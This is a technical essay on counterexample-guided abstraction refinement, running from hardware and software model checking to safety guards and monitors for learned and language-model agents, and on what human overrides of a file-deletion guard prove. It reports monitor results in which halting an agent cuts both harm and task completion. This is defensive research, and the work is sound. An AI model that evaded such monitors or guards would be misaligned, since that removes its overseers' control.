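# Refining an Agent's Safety Abstractions from Human Corrections with Counterexample-Guided Methods

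## How counterexample-guided abstraction refinement works

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) is a method from program verification, which tries to prove that a program or circuit can never do something its designers have ruled out. The method starts with a crude model of the system that groups many different situations into the same category. If a search of this model finds a violation, the method tests whether the real system could produce it. If not, the method splits one category just enough to remove the false alarm, then searches again. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the whole cycle for hardware designs in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They trace the idea of learning from false alarms to Kurshan's localization reduction, which could only keep a variable whole or drop it. Their method can merge some of a variable's values and keep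 others separate.

A learned agent also depends on categories. Suppose a software agent tidies someone's files, and a guard allows or blocks each action according to its category. If "deleting a file" is a single category, the guard must either block every deletion, even of temporary files nobody needs, or allow every deletion, even of the only copy of a signed contract. A person watching the agent will start to correct it, overriding some blocks and stopping some actions. Overriding a needless block is a lot like the false alarm that makes CEGAR split a category. Whether an override can also guide a split depends on what information CEGAR gets from a false alarm.

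### Concrete states and cells

Verification tools treat a system as a set of states with transitions between them. A *concrete state* is a situation in full detail; for a program, that means the value of every variable at one moment. A run begins in an initial state and follows transitions from there. *Model checking* is the automatic search for a run that breaks a stated property. It is hard because each added variable multiplies the number of possible states. Two variables with four values each and one with two values give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and a circuit with 500 one-bit memory elements has up to $2^{500}$, about $10^{150}$. Compact encodings of large sets of states help a good deal. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003 journal version) cites checks of systems with more than $10^{120}$ states, but the checkers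 of the time could still fail on large industrial designs.

The way out is to check a smaller model. An *abstraction* is a function $h$ that sends each concrete state to one of a smaller number of abstract states. All the concrete states that $h$ sends to the same place form a *cell*, and the abstract model treats the cell as if it were one state. Clarke and colleagues let the abstract model move from cell $\hat d_1$ to cell $\hat d_2$ if any concrete state in $\hat d_1$ has a transition to any concrete state in $\hat d_2$. In symbols, with $R$ for the concrete transitions and $\hat R$ for the abstract ones:

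$$\hat R(\hat d_1,\hat d_2) \iff \exists d_1\,\exists d_2:\; h(d_1)=\hat d_1,\; h(d_2)=\hat d_2,\; R(d_1,d_2)$$

Likewise, a cell is initial if any state in it is initial. This construction is called *existential abstraction*, after the "there exists" in its definition.

The smallest example in the 2000 paper is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose someone wants to prove that the light always turns red again, using an abstract model that merges green and yellow into one cell, *go*, and leaves red by itself. The abstract light can pass from red to *go* because the real one turns from red to green, and from *go* to red because yellow turns to red. It can also pass from *go* to *go*, because the change from green to yellow happens inside the cell. In the abstract model this last step can repeat forever, which gives a run (red, *go*, *go*, *go*, ...)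 that never returns to red and that the real light doesn't have.

A violation like this one, which occurs in the abstract model but in no run of the real system, is a *spurious counterexample*. It arises when an abstract path joins transitions that belong to different states in the same cell. Green can move to another go state and yellow cannot, but the abstract model no longer distinguishes the two after they are merged.

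### Why a pass counts and a failure may not

The gluing only ever adds behaviour. If the real system can go from $s_1$ to $s_2$ to $s_3$, then the abstract model can go from $h(s_1)$ to $h(s_2)$ to $h(s_3)$, straight from the definition. Every real run therefore has an abstract counterpart, and the abstract model is an *over-approximation*: it allows everything the real system does and possibly more. Clarke and colleagues turn this into their first theorem. Write $M$ for the concrete model, $\hat M$ for the abstract one and $\varphi$ for the property. Then

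$$\hat M \models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; M \models \varphi$$

or in words, if the property holds in the abstract model, it holds in the real one. The theorem covers properties in a logic called ACTL*, which can only make claims about *all* runs, such as "on every run, red comes back". If all the abstract runs are fine, the real ones are fine too, since each of them has a counterpart among the abstract runs. A claim that *some* run exists does not carry over, because the run in question may be one that the merger invented. The arrow has no reverse either, as the traffic light shows.

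Over-approximation gives the method a property usually called *soundness*, which means that whatever the method declares safe is safe. Present-day tools rely on this property. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes a verifier that builds a graph of abstract states covering everything the program can reach, so any reachable error in the program also appears as a reachable error in the graph. Under-approximation instead removes behaviour from the model. Any violation found there is real, but finding none does not prove the system safe, so under-approximation is a poor basis for a safety claim.

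The theorem requires all the states in a cell to agree on every basic fact that the property mentions. The traffic light meets this condition because its property mentions only red, and red has its own cell. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, a survey chapter by Rümmer (2025), instead defines a set of error states and counts a cell as an error cell if it contains any of them. Under either arrangement, no cell treated as harmless in the model contains an error state. A coarse cell can only make it unclear whether a run reaches an error. This is a much milder loss of detail than in the file-deletion example, where the guard has a single label for the harmless case and the disaster.

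"Red always comes back" is strictly a liveness property, because only an infinite run can violate it. A *safety property* is one that a finite run can violate, as defined in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a 2011 retrospective on a Microsoft verifier. The journal version by Clarke and colleagues also has a traffic-light example of a safety property. It adds a car that is either stopped or driving. The car may drive at the next moment only if the light is green now, and the light may stay as it is or move to its next colour. The property is that the car never drives while the light is red. It holds because a driving car had a green light a moment ago, and a green light can only stay green or turn yellow.

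Merging green and yellow in this system preserves the property if the merger applies to the light and car together. No concrete transition of the combined system ends in "red and driving", so no abstract one does. But a tool then has to work out the transitions of the full system first, which often takes too much computation for a large design. Abstracting each component separately and combining the results takes less computation but produces more spurious counterexamples. In this system, the light on its own can go from the merged colour to red (because yellow can), and the car on its own can drive after the merged colour (because it can after green), so the combined model allows the car to drive at a red light. The theorem still applies to this rougher model, since it is only a further over-approximation.

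### The loop

Before the loop starts, Clarke and colleagues build the initial cells from the program's text. They collect every basic condition that appears in the property or in a branch of the program, and put two states in the same cell if every condition has the same truth value in both. This keeps the program's branches but drops most of the variables' values. One of their examples has two variables $x$ and $y$, each with values 0, 1 and 2, and a reset switch. The conditions are $x=y$, $x<y$, $y=2$ and whether the switch is on. The nine pairs $(x,y)$ fall into five cells: (0,0) goes with (1,1), (0,2) goes with (1,2), the three pairs in which $x$ is larger go together, and (0,1) and (2,2) are each alone. With the switch, 18 concrete states become 10 abstract ones.

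The model checker then searches the abstract model for a violation. If it finds none, the theorem applies and verification is complete. If it finds one, the next step is to replay it on the concrete system.

A replay works forward through sets of states. Say the abstract violation is a path through the cells $\hat s_1, \hat s_2, \dots, \hat s_n$. Let $S_1$ be the initial states in the first cell. Take every state that the real system can reach from $S_1$ in one step, keep those that lie in cell $\hat s_2$, and call the result $S_2$. Carry on in the same way:

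$$S_i = \mathrm{Img}(S_{i-1},R)\,\cap\, h^{-1}(\hat s_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Img}$ gives the states reachable in one step, and $h^{-1}(\hat s_i)$ is the set of concrete states in cell $\hat s_i$. Clarke and colleagues prove that the violation is real exactly when none of these sets is empty. If one is empty, the real system cannot follow the path beyond that point, and the counterexample is spurious.

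Their worked example has twelve concrete states in four cells: {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} and {10,11,12}. The checker reports an abstract path through all four cells in order. The replay starts with $S_1$ = {1,2,3} and reaches $S_2$ = {4,5,6} after one step. From there, the only state it can reach in the third cell is 9, so $S_3$ = {9}. State 9 has no transition into the fourth cell, so $S_4$ is empty and the real system cannot complete the abstract path.

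The abstract model had a transition from the third cell to the fourth because state 7 leads into {10,11,12}, even though no run ever reaches state 7. The journal version calls 9 a *dead-end* state, 7 a *bad* state, and 8 an *irrelevant* state, since no run reaches 8 and it leads nowhere relevant. The false alarm arose because 9 and 7 shared a cell, and separating them removes it. State 8 can go with either. Clarke and colleagues' program puts irrelevant states with the bad ones, which gives the new cells {9} and {7,8}. The path can enter {9} but can't continue from there, and no transition leads from {4,5,6} into {7,8}.

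This false alarm cannot come back, because later rounds only split cells further, and every path in a finer model corresponds to a path in the coarser model it came from. *Refinement*, in the strict sense, means splitting existing cells without moving anything from one to another.

Violations that go round for ever, like the one at the traffic light, need an extra step, since nobody can replay an infinite path. It turns out to be enough to go round the loop a limited number of times. If some cell in the loop has $m$ concrete states, then after $m+1$ visits to it the real system must have repeated a state, and a repeated state means a real infinite run. For the light, the cell *go* has two members, so three visits will do. The replay gives {red}, then {green}, then {yellow}, then nothing, because yellow leads only to red. Yellow is the dead end, green is the bad state, and the loop splits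 them, which returns the original light. (The 2000 paper puts the bound at $m$ visits, which is one too few here: red, green, yellow is a perfectly good finite path. The journal version has $m+1$.)

### Choosing a split, and stopping

The twelve-state example offered hardly any choice about where to split. In general, many splits are adequate, and the coarsest is best because it keeps the abstract model small. Clarke and colleagues show that finding the coarsest split is NP-hard, so no efficient method can find it in every case unless P = NP.

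Finding the coarsest split that works is hard because of how the tool represents cells. It groups the values of each variable, or of each small cluster of related variables, and a cell is a combination of such groups. A cell can therefore be split only by grouping some variable's values more finely, which cuts straight across the whole cell. The journal version gives an example of a cell with two variables of three values each, nine states in all, where one adequate refinement produces six new cells and another produces four. Irrelevant states make the search hard because each can be grouped with either the dead ends or the bad states, and the choices interact. Without irrelevant states the search would be easy, since two values of a variable can stay together exactly when swapping one for the other never changes whether a state is a dead end. As a shortcut, the tool treats irrelevant states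 as bad ones so that this rule always applies. The resulting splits are correct but sometimes finer than necessary.

The last theorem of the 2000 paper shows that the procedure terminates on finite systems. Each split adds at least one cell, and a cell with a single state cannot split, so a system with $N$ concrete states allows at most $N-1$ splits. The procedure must therefore end with a proof or a real counterexample for every property in the logic whose violations take the form of a path or a loop. With infinitely many states, the argument fails and the procedure may run forever. Even for finite systems, a bound such as $2^{500}$ splits is too large to guarantee an answer in a reasonable time, so practical tools can also time out. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (2025) lists timeout as a separate outcome, after which the program may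 be correct or incorrect. The method's usefulness in practice depends on whether a handful of splits is usually enough.

In their 2000 paper, Clarke and colleagues added counterexample-guided abstraction refinement to NuSMV, an existing model checker, and compared it with NuSMV using a standard technique that discards variables with no influence on the property. The difference was negligible on the smallest designs, but on a model of a PCI bus the new method reduced running time by about three quarters. The journal version adds three industrial designs from Synopsys. On the largest, which has 190 variables, the new method was about forty times faster.

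Counterexample-guided refinement drew attention for its result on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. The design had about 350 variables, corresponding to some 500 one-bit memory elements, and two leading model checkers had failed to verify it. A program using the method abstracted 144 of the variables, refined the abstraction only three times, which is very few for a system of that size, and found a previously unknown bug. But Fujitsu's engineers had done part of the simplification before the program was applied. The original design ran to about 61,500 lines of code, and they used their understanding of the chip to decide what could safely be removed. They left out three units and then the data path, the circuitry that carries values and doesn't steer the control logic.

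### Where new distinctions come from

Hardware has finitely many states, so in principle a tool can always split a cell by listing its members. Software often has no such list. An alternative is *predicate abstraction*. As Rümmer describes it, one picks $k$ predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the program's variables such as $x>0$, and puts two states in the same cell if every predicate has the same truth value in both. This gives at most $2^k$ cells, each named by a string of $k$ bits. With no predicates, all states are in one cell, and refining the abstraction means adding a predicate.

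The SLAM project at Microsoft used this method to check Windows device drivers, the small programs that connect the operating system to hardware. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* gives the example of a lock that a program must acquire and release in strict alternation. The code acquires the lock if $x>0$, does some work, and later releases the lock if $x>0$. SLAM starts with one predicate, taken from the rule, which records whether the lock is held. It doesn't track $x$, so in the abstract program each "if" condition can be true or false independently of the other. The checker finds a path that breaks the rule by releasing the lock without first acquiring it.

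SLAM replays this path by collecting the conditions under which the real program would follow it. The program skips the first branch only if $x>0$ is false and enters the second only if $x>0$ is true, so no value of $x$ allows both. SLAM extracts the predicate $x>0$ from the proof of this contradiction and adds it to the abstraction. In the next round, the abstraction takes either both branches or neither, which removes the faulty path, and the check succeeds. SLAM does not need to track the program's other variables, which in this example include a counter and two buffers.

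In this example, the missing predicate appeared in the program's text. *Craig interpolation* is a more general way to find one. It splits a spurious path at some point, with a formula $A$ describing everything before the split and a formula $B$ describing everything after it, including the error at the end. Since the path is impossible, $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true. An interpolant is a formula $I$ that follows from $A$, contradicts $B$, and uses only symbols that occur in both, apart from the built-in symbols of the theory in use, such as arithmetic. It summarises why the first part of the path makes the second part impossible. In the lock example, $A$ includes $x\le 0$ and $B$ includes $x>0$, so $x\le 0$ is an interpolant.

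In Rümmer's running example, the technique produces something less obvious. A short program computes Fibonacci numbers in a loop, with two variables $a$ and $b$ that start at 0 and 1, and the claim is that the result is never negative. If the path that goes through the loop twice is cut after the first pass, one possible interpolant is $b\ge 1$. This comparison appears nowhere in the program, but it is just what the proof needs, because the next pass copies $b$ into $a$.

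For a full refinement, the tool cuts the path at every step and adds the resulting chain of interpolants $I_1, I_2, \dots, I_m$ as new predicates. $I_1$ is true in every initial state. Whenever $I_i$ is true, $I_{i+1}$ is true one step later, and $I_m$ contradicts the error. So no path of that length in the refined model can end in an error, but a longer or shorter one might, and the loop may need more rounds to rule it out. In *Abstractions from proofs*, Henzinger, Jhala and colleagues (2004) added interpolation to their model checker Blast and applied it to C programs of more than 130,000 lines. They say it could handle larger programs than earlier approaches because the resulting abstractions were small.

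Interpolation can combine the program's variables in ways that no programmer wrote down, but it cannot introduce anything that the formulas $A$ and $B$ leave out. If the model has no variable for some feature of the situation, no proof about the model will produce a predicate for it.

Other tools refine more coarsely. *NeuroAbs* (2026) speeds up the checking of hardware designs by rewriting some of their statements in a simpler, less definite form. After a spurious counterexample, it restores an original statement. To choose which one, it first reduces the counterexample to the signals that matter for the violation. In one example, a single input remains, and the tool restores the corresponding statement. This is closer to Kurshan's all-or-nothing scheme than to splitting one cell, but refinement is still triggered by a spurious counterexample.

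### What the method relies on

All of these variants rely on a model, a stated property and an exact replay.

The soundness theorem applies to the real system only if the model contains every transition that system can make. A circuit's design can serve as the model, but a device driver's code is not enough, because a driver does nothing until the operating system calls it. SLAM's developers wrote simplified stand-ins for the relevant parts of Windows by hand. They note that a stand-in should ideally allow everything the real function does, but nothing in the loop checks this. On one family of drivers, 90 per cent of the defects reported by the 2009 version of the tool were true bugs. At least some of the false alarms presumably came from stand-ins that allowed too much, since replaying a defect with the same stand-ins cannot reveal that error. A stand-in that allowed too little would be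 worse, because it could hide a real bug without any sign that the bug had been missed.

CEGAR can identify which distinctions matter for a property, but people must choose the property and state it precisely before the loop begins. For Windows drivers, writing these properties as rules was a large part of the work. The team wrote the first rules with help from experts on the driver interface, tested them on real drivers and revised them after talking to the drivers' owners. A senior manager remarked at the time that "it takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules". By the 2009 release, which had more than 210 rules, formal verification experts had written only 60. Engineers and interns without that background had written or reworked the rest.

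The replay must correctly determine whether the real system can produce the violation and, if it cannot, show why. In the twelve-state example, the replay found that the path breaks at the third cell, and the transitions then showed that states 9 and 7 must be separated, while state 8 can go with either. In the lock example, the replay produced a proof that contained the predicate. With only a verdict of "false alarm", the tool would have had no basis for choosing which cell to split or where to split it.

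## Automatic refinement for learned agents

A learned agent acts according to a *policy*, a function that takes the current state and returns an action. The policy is usually a neural network, usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a numerical reward. To run counterexample-guided refinement on such an agent, a tool must analyze both what each action would do in the environment and which action the network will output. Several groups have built this loop without a person in it, using a solver, a simulator or a log of past runs to supply the counterexamples. Human corrections would have to replace these sources.

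The easiest check does not model the environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls it step-wise verification. It checks only whether the policy selects an unsafe action in a given range of states, such as "forward" with an obstacle directly ahead. But an agent can also reach an unsafe state through a series of actions that each look harmless, and a tool has to analyze whole runs to catch this.

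### Violations the policy would never commit

Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied CEGAR to whole runs of a fixed neural policy. They group states by predicates, as SLAM does, but keep an abstract transition only if the policy would take it. With $\pi(s)$ for the action that the policy selects in state $s$, the abstract graph has a step from cell $\hat s$ to cell $\hat s'$ by action $a$ under this condition:

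$$\hat R_\pi(\hat s,a,\hat s') \iff \exists s\,\exists s':\; h(s)=\hat s,\; h(s')=\hat s',\; R(s,a,s'),\; \pi(s)=a$$

The last clause is new. The graph, called a *policy predicate abstraction*, is still an over-approximation, but only of this one policy's behaviour. A proof therefore no longer applies once someone retrains the network.

For each possible abstract step, a constraint solver looks for a concrete state that fits, using a query that contains one copy of the network. Checking a whole path in a single query would take one copy per step, which quickly requires too much computation. The earlier 2022 version required people to pick the predicates by hand, and its running time depended heavily on how many they picked. With few predicates, each query covers a large region of the network's inputs and is slow, but adding predicates rapidly increases the number of cells. The 2023 version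 starts with no predicates and derives them from counterexamples.

When the search finds an abstract path to an unsafe cell, the tool first ignores the network and checks whether the environment allows that sequence of actions. If it doesn't, the violation is spurious in the ordinary way. The tool then adds the failed condition as a predicate, along with what would have to be true at each earlier step for that condition to hold. For example, if an action loads one package onto a truck, the truck must hold more than two packages before the action to hold more than three afterwards.

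If the environment allows the sequence, the tool takes one concrete run and evaluates the network on each state along it. The violation can still be spurious, because the policy would act differently even though the run is physically possible. This kind of spurious violation does not arise in hardware.

One of the benchmarks has a truck that carries packages over a bridge with limited capacity. In a simplified version, the bridge holds four packages, and the policy drives onto it with up to three and stays put with more. If a single cell contains every state in which the truck is waiting at the bridge, the abstract graph has a step onto the bridge, because the policy would cross with one package. That step leads to a cell that includes overloaded trucks, so the search reports a violation. The environment allows a matching run, in which the truck takes on five packages and drives, but the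 policy does not select "drive" with five packages aboard.

The ideal new predicate would describe exactly where the policy's output switches. For a neural network this boundary can be very complicated, and Vinzent and colleagues leave this approach to future work. The better of their two methods, *witness splitting*, compares the state where the policy deviates from the path with a witness, a state in the same cell where the policy selects the required action. If the deviating state has five packages and the witness has one, the new predicate is "more than one package". If the next witness has three packages, the next predicate is "more than three", which removes the false alarm. The alternative, *concretization exclusion*, isolates the deviating state, here with the predicates "at most four" and "at least six". It was faster on some easy problems but solved three fewer problems overall.

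As a shortcut, the tool tests only one concrete run. Another run with the same actions might be a real violation, in which case the tool refines when it could have stopped. This takes extra time but doesn't make the final result wrong, since splitting cells never removes real behaviour and the violation will turn up again later. Each round still splits at least one cell, so on a finite state space the tool eventually gives the right answer, as CEGAR does for hardware.

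The experiments covered 27 policies for block-stacking, sliding-tile and transport problems, with a twelve-hour limit for each. Witness splitting proved 14 policies safe, found real violations in 6 and ran out of time on 7. The proofs took between nine seconds and nearly twelve hours. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, found the same six violations, some of them much faster, but proved no policy safe. Most refinement rounds concerned the environment rather than the network, including 54 of 66 on one tile puzzle. The method became less effective at around 80 predicates, and the networks were far smaller than any language model, with only two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons.

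### Training on the cells themselves

Trainify, a prototype tool from 2022, avoids policy-induced false alarms by assigning the same action to every state in a cell. Each cell is a box, with an interval for each variable, and the policy network receives the ends of these intervals as input instead of the exact state.

One of Trainify's test problems is a car in a valley that has to rock back and forth to reach the hilltop at position 0.45. A state consists of a position and a velocity. Trainify trains a policy on coarse boxes of states, then works out where the car could be one step after leaving each box and adds a transition to every box that this region touches. The network runs only once per box, so its size hardly affects verification time. If the required property fails at some box, Trainify halves the box and resumes training. It cuts only along variables that appear in the property,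 because halving all $n$ variables would turn one box into $2^n$. The requirement that the car eventually reaches the hilltop involves only position, so the box with positions 0 to 0.2 and velocities 0 to 0.02 is split at position 0.1.

Trainify splits the box whether the violation is real or spurious. It does not replay the counterexample to check, because that would require the concrete initial state that led to the violation, which the abstraction has discarded. The counterexample determines which box to split, but Trainify always splits it through the middle, regardless of what went wrong inside.

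Even so, the tool verified every property it was given on six standard control problems. Its policies earned more reward than conventionally trained ones in four of ten comparisons, equal reward in four and less in two. But the tool needs the exact equations of motion, and plain boxes suit only problems with few variables.

Retraining also weakens two of the guarantees from hardware verification. A new policy has new transitions, so a violation removed in one round can return in a later one. A continuous state space has no smallest cell, so the loop isn't guaranteed to end. The result is still sound, because the last check covers the final policy on the final cells and doesn't depend on how the tool produced them.

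### Cells built from experience

*Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) does not use the equations. Its agent learns that a state is unsafe only by entering it. From the agent's exploration record, the method computes a smallest set of boxes that covers every unsafe state visited so far and includes at most a fixed fraction of the visited safe states (5 per cent in three experiments, 15 per cent in the fourth). The method treats everything outside the boxes as safe, including states the agent has never visited.

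Ji and Filieri's method splits a supposedly safe cell when the agent reaches an unsafe state inside it. Their coarse model misses some unsafe states, so the evidence for a split comes from an accident rather than from a false alarm, as in CEGAR.

To keep the model small, the method also merges neighbouring cells that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities. It reduced a grid of 3,200 states to 30 cells, and a continuous map of Martian terrain to 149. After merging, an old cell may not be a union of new ones, so the procedure is not strictly refinement.

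The method also uses the counterexamples to train the agent. If violations become too frequent, a model checker extracts small pieces of the abstract model in which the agent is likely to reach an unsafe cell. The agent then practises offline in these pieces and receives a penalty whenever it reaches one. For each simulated step, the method looks up a recorded transition between the same two cells and drops the simulation if there is none. This form of replay is weak because two consecutive steps can come from different concrete states in the same cell, which is also how spurious paths arise.

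In four simulated environments, the share of exploration that stayed safe rose by an average of 40.3 per cent over standard training. The abstract describes this as a 40.3 per cent reduction in violations, but the reduction calculated from the results table is about 29 per cent. The largest gain was on the 3,200-state grid, where the safe share rose from 0.30 to 0.57, leaving 43 per cent of exploration unsafe. The method guarantees only that every unsafe state already visited lies in a cell marked unsafe.

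### Repairing the policy and keeping the categories

In hardware verification, a real counterexample ends the loop, and an engineer has to fix the design. More training can fix a learned policy, so another family of methods uses counterexamples to change the policy without changing the categories.

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) studies apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. The agent assumes that the expert is maximising a reward of the form $\omega^T f(s)$, where $f(s)$ is a fixed list of features of the state and $\omega$ is a list of unknown weights. Experts normally demonstrate success, so the agent gets no examples of failure. Zhou and Li used an 8 × 8 grid with some unsafe squares, where one move in five goes in a random direction. The expert's policy had a 24.6 per cent chance of entering an unsafe square within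 64 steps. An agent trained on 10,000 of the expert's demonstrations, none of which entered an unsafe square, had an 82.6 per cent chance of doing so.

Their remedy is to have a model checker test each learned policy against a limit on this probability. If the policy fails, the checker returns a set of unsafe runs that together exceed the limit, and these serve as negative examples. Write $\mu$ for the average discounted feature totals of a policy or set of runs. The learner chooses the weights that make the smallest value of the following expression as large as possible:

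$$k\,\omega^T(\mu_E-\mu_\pi)+(1-k)\,\omega^T(\mu_{\tilde\pi}-\mu_{cex})$$

Here $E$ is the expert, $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are policies that have already passed the check, and *cex* is a counterexample. The number $k$ balances imitating the expert against avoiding failures. With a limit of 20 per cent, the learned policy measured 19.0 per cent, and with a limit of 5 per cent it measured 4.2 per cent, far safer than the expert. The scheme resembles *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis* (CEGIS), in which a learner proposes a candidate, receives a counterexample, and proposes another. The features stay fixed, so the agent never gains new distinctions.

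Model checking limits Zhou and Li to small state spaces. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) replaces the model checker with a statistical search for failures in a simulator. "Refinement" here means adjusting the policy rather than splitting cells. The search varies starting conditions and physical parameters, such as the mass of a cart, to find runs that break a rule written as inequalities, such as a limit on a lunar lander's tilt when it is less than five metres from the ground. The method then trains a small auxiliary policy from the states just before each failure and nudges the original policy towards it only in those states.

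The search found an average of about 174 failures in a cart-pole policy and about 41 in a lunar-lander policy before repair, and none in either afterward. The pendulum results are unclear because the table lists 89 failures after repair, while the text reports none for any repaired policy. Finding no failures in 200 trials does not prove that none exist, and the method offers no formal guarantee.

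Repair loops can also return to an earlier policy. In *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, Boetius and Leue (2024) proposed training a policy against a second network that predicts whether a state will lead to danger. They did not test the design experimentally. They note that the second network's predictions can become less accurate on old counterexamples as it learns new ones, and the policy may then revert to its original behavior. Keeping the old unsafe runs in the training data prevents that particular cycle.

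The most recent of these methods, *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026), does produce proofs. Its policy is a decision tree, which divides the state space into boxes with one action each. A verifier takes the set of all starting states, cuts it along the tree's boundaries, moves each piece forward one step and repeats. It replaces each piece with a simple shape that contains it, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but an "unsafe" verdict may be spurious. After an "unsafe" verdict, VESPA traces the pieces that caused it back in time (ten steps for the cart-pole problem) and starts half of the new training episodes there.

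For the valley car, this turned an unsafe policy into a provably safe one in 53 of 60 runs. For cart-pole, the average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, out of a target of 200. The same loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to get as far as VESPA did in two. High reward was a poor guide to safety. One cart-pole policy with nearly perfect reward was provably safe for only 27 steps.

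VESPA trains on spurious and real violations alike. This waste is probably tolerable, since the policy is only trained on some situations it may never encounter. Distinguishing the two matters much more for refinement, because a spurious violation is the evidence that a cell is too coarse.

A tool that can change either the rule or the categories needs a way to choose between them. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (2025) contains a simple test, although it is about abstractions of physical systems, not learned policies. An inner CEGIS loop searches for a relation between the system and its abstraction, and adds each counterexample to the learner's data. An outer loop splits cells only when the learner can find no relation that fits the data. The same test would work for the guard with the single category "deleting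 a file". If one deletion should have been allowed and another blocked, no rule on that category fits both cases, so the category has to be split.

### Categories chosen by experts

A language-model agent has no equations of motion, and its network is far too large for the solvers above. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead has experts define the cells, then learns from logs how the agent moves among them. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The experts supply three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed.

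ProbGuard counts how often the agent went from each cell to each other cell and turns the counts into a *Markov chain*, a model in which the chance of the next step depends only on the current cell. In the stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned it on next 31 times, a probability of about 17 per cent. For the household agent, ProbGuard also adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that those missing from the logs don't get probability zero. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current cell onwards. If this falls below a threshold, the monitor halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

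Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, by now an old model:

| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevents nearly all the harm, but mostly by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. In a separate test on simulated driving, the monitor warned of one collision 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold it also raised false alarms in every safe scenario. False alarms fell to 75 per cent of safe scenarios at 0.5 and disappeared at 0.3, where the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

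Part of the problem may be too little data. Each Markov chain was built from 30 recorded runs, whereas a statistical guarantee would have required at least 530 for the household tasks, and about 100,000 for some of them. More runs would not help if the cells are wrong, and Wang and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover this case. For instance, the stove predicates record whether the agent is in the kitchen but not whether anyone else is. If the user is standing at the stove, an alarm about the agent leaving is false, but ProbGuard will keep raising it however many runs it records. ProbGuard does not use false alarms to split cells, and Wang and colleagues list abstraction refinement as future work.

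### Who says what is unsafe

The systems in this section find counterexamples in different ways, but in each case someone had already specified what counts as a violation. This takes one line for a simulated cart-pole, since everyone agrees that the pole shouldn't fall over, but it is much harder for agents that handle people's files or money. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

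Ji and Filieri's method requires the least input, since it needs only a label of "safe" or "unsafe" on each state the agent reaches and no formula for danger. In their experiments, the simulator provided these labels. A person watching an agent could also provide them, and could sometimes step in before the agent reached the unsafe state.

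## What a human correction proves

Suppose a person provides the labels by watching the file-tidying agent and correcting it. A correction can stop, override, relabel or redirect something the agent did or proposed. To compare a correction with a spurious counterexample, let $c$ be a concrete case, here one proposed deletion with every detail of the file and its circumstances. The abstraction $h$ puts the case in the cell $h(c)$, and the guard's decision $G(h(c))$, "allow" or "block", depends only on that cell. The person's verdict $v(c)$, "safe" or "unsafe", can depend on anything about the case. A *false alarm* is a case that the guard blocks and the person judges safe, and a *missed hazard* is one that the guard allows and the person judges unsafe.

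| | Spurious counterexample | False alarm | Missed hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | A model checker finds a path and an exact replay rejects it | A person overrides a block | A person stops or condemns an allowed action |
| What it refutes | The claim that some real run follows this path | The block, for one case | The claim that everything the guard allows is safe |
| What removes it | A split that separates two groups of states | Allowing the cell, splitting it, or exempting the case | Blocking the cell, splitting it, or blocking the case |

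Many corrections fit neither of the last two columns because the person objects to something other than danger. Often the person does nothing, and a designer may be tempted to count that as approval.

### Overriding a block

A false alarm is most like a spurious counterexample, since in both the concrete facts don't support a warning. But the replay in CEGAR covers more than a human override does. It works with whole sets of states, so when it rejects an abstract path, it has ruled out every real run that could match. A person who overrides the block on an old build log has looked at only one file. There may be ten thousand others in the same cell, and the override doesn't show that any of them are safe.

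The replay also shows which states the split has to separate, such as state 9 from state 7 in the twelve-state example. Clarke and colleagues point out that there is always a state like 7, because the abstract model contains a transition only if some concrete state makes it. A human override doesn't guarantee that such a state exists. The cell may contain a signed contract that justifies the block, or it may contain nothing dangerous and the guard's designer blocked it out of general caution. In the latter case the right repair is to allow the whole cell without splitting it, but the override looks the same in both cases.

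### Stopping an allowed action

For a guard, being an over-approximation means that the blocked cases include all the unsafe ones:

$$\{c : v(c)=\text{unsafe}\}\;\subseteq\;\{c : G(h(c))=\text{block}\}$$

A missed hazard refutes this claim, whereas a false alarm only shows that the set on the right is larger than it needs to be. CEGAR has no step for handling a missed hazard because its abstract model contains every transition of the concrete model by construction, so the loop never checks whether a hazard has been left out.

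In CEGAR, a real counterexample exposes a fault in the circuit or program under test, and the abstraction has worked as intended. But if the agent deletes a contract because the guard allowed it, the guard itself is at fault. Ji and Filieri's method, which splits a "safe" cell after the agent has an accident there, is one of the few described so far that start from this kind of evidence.

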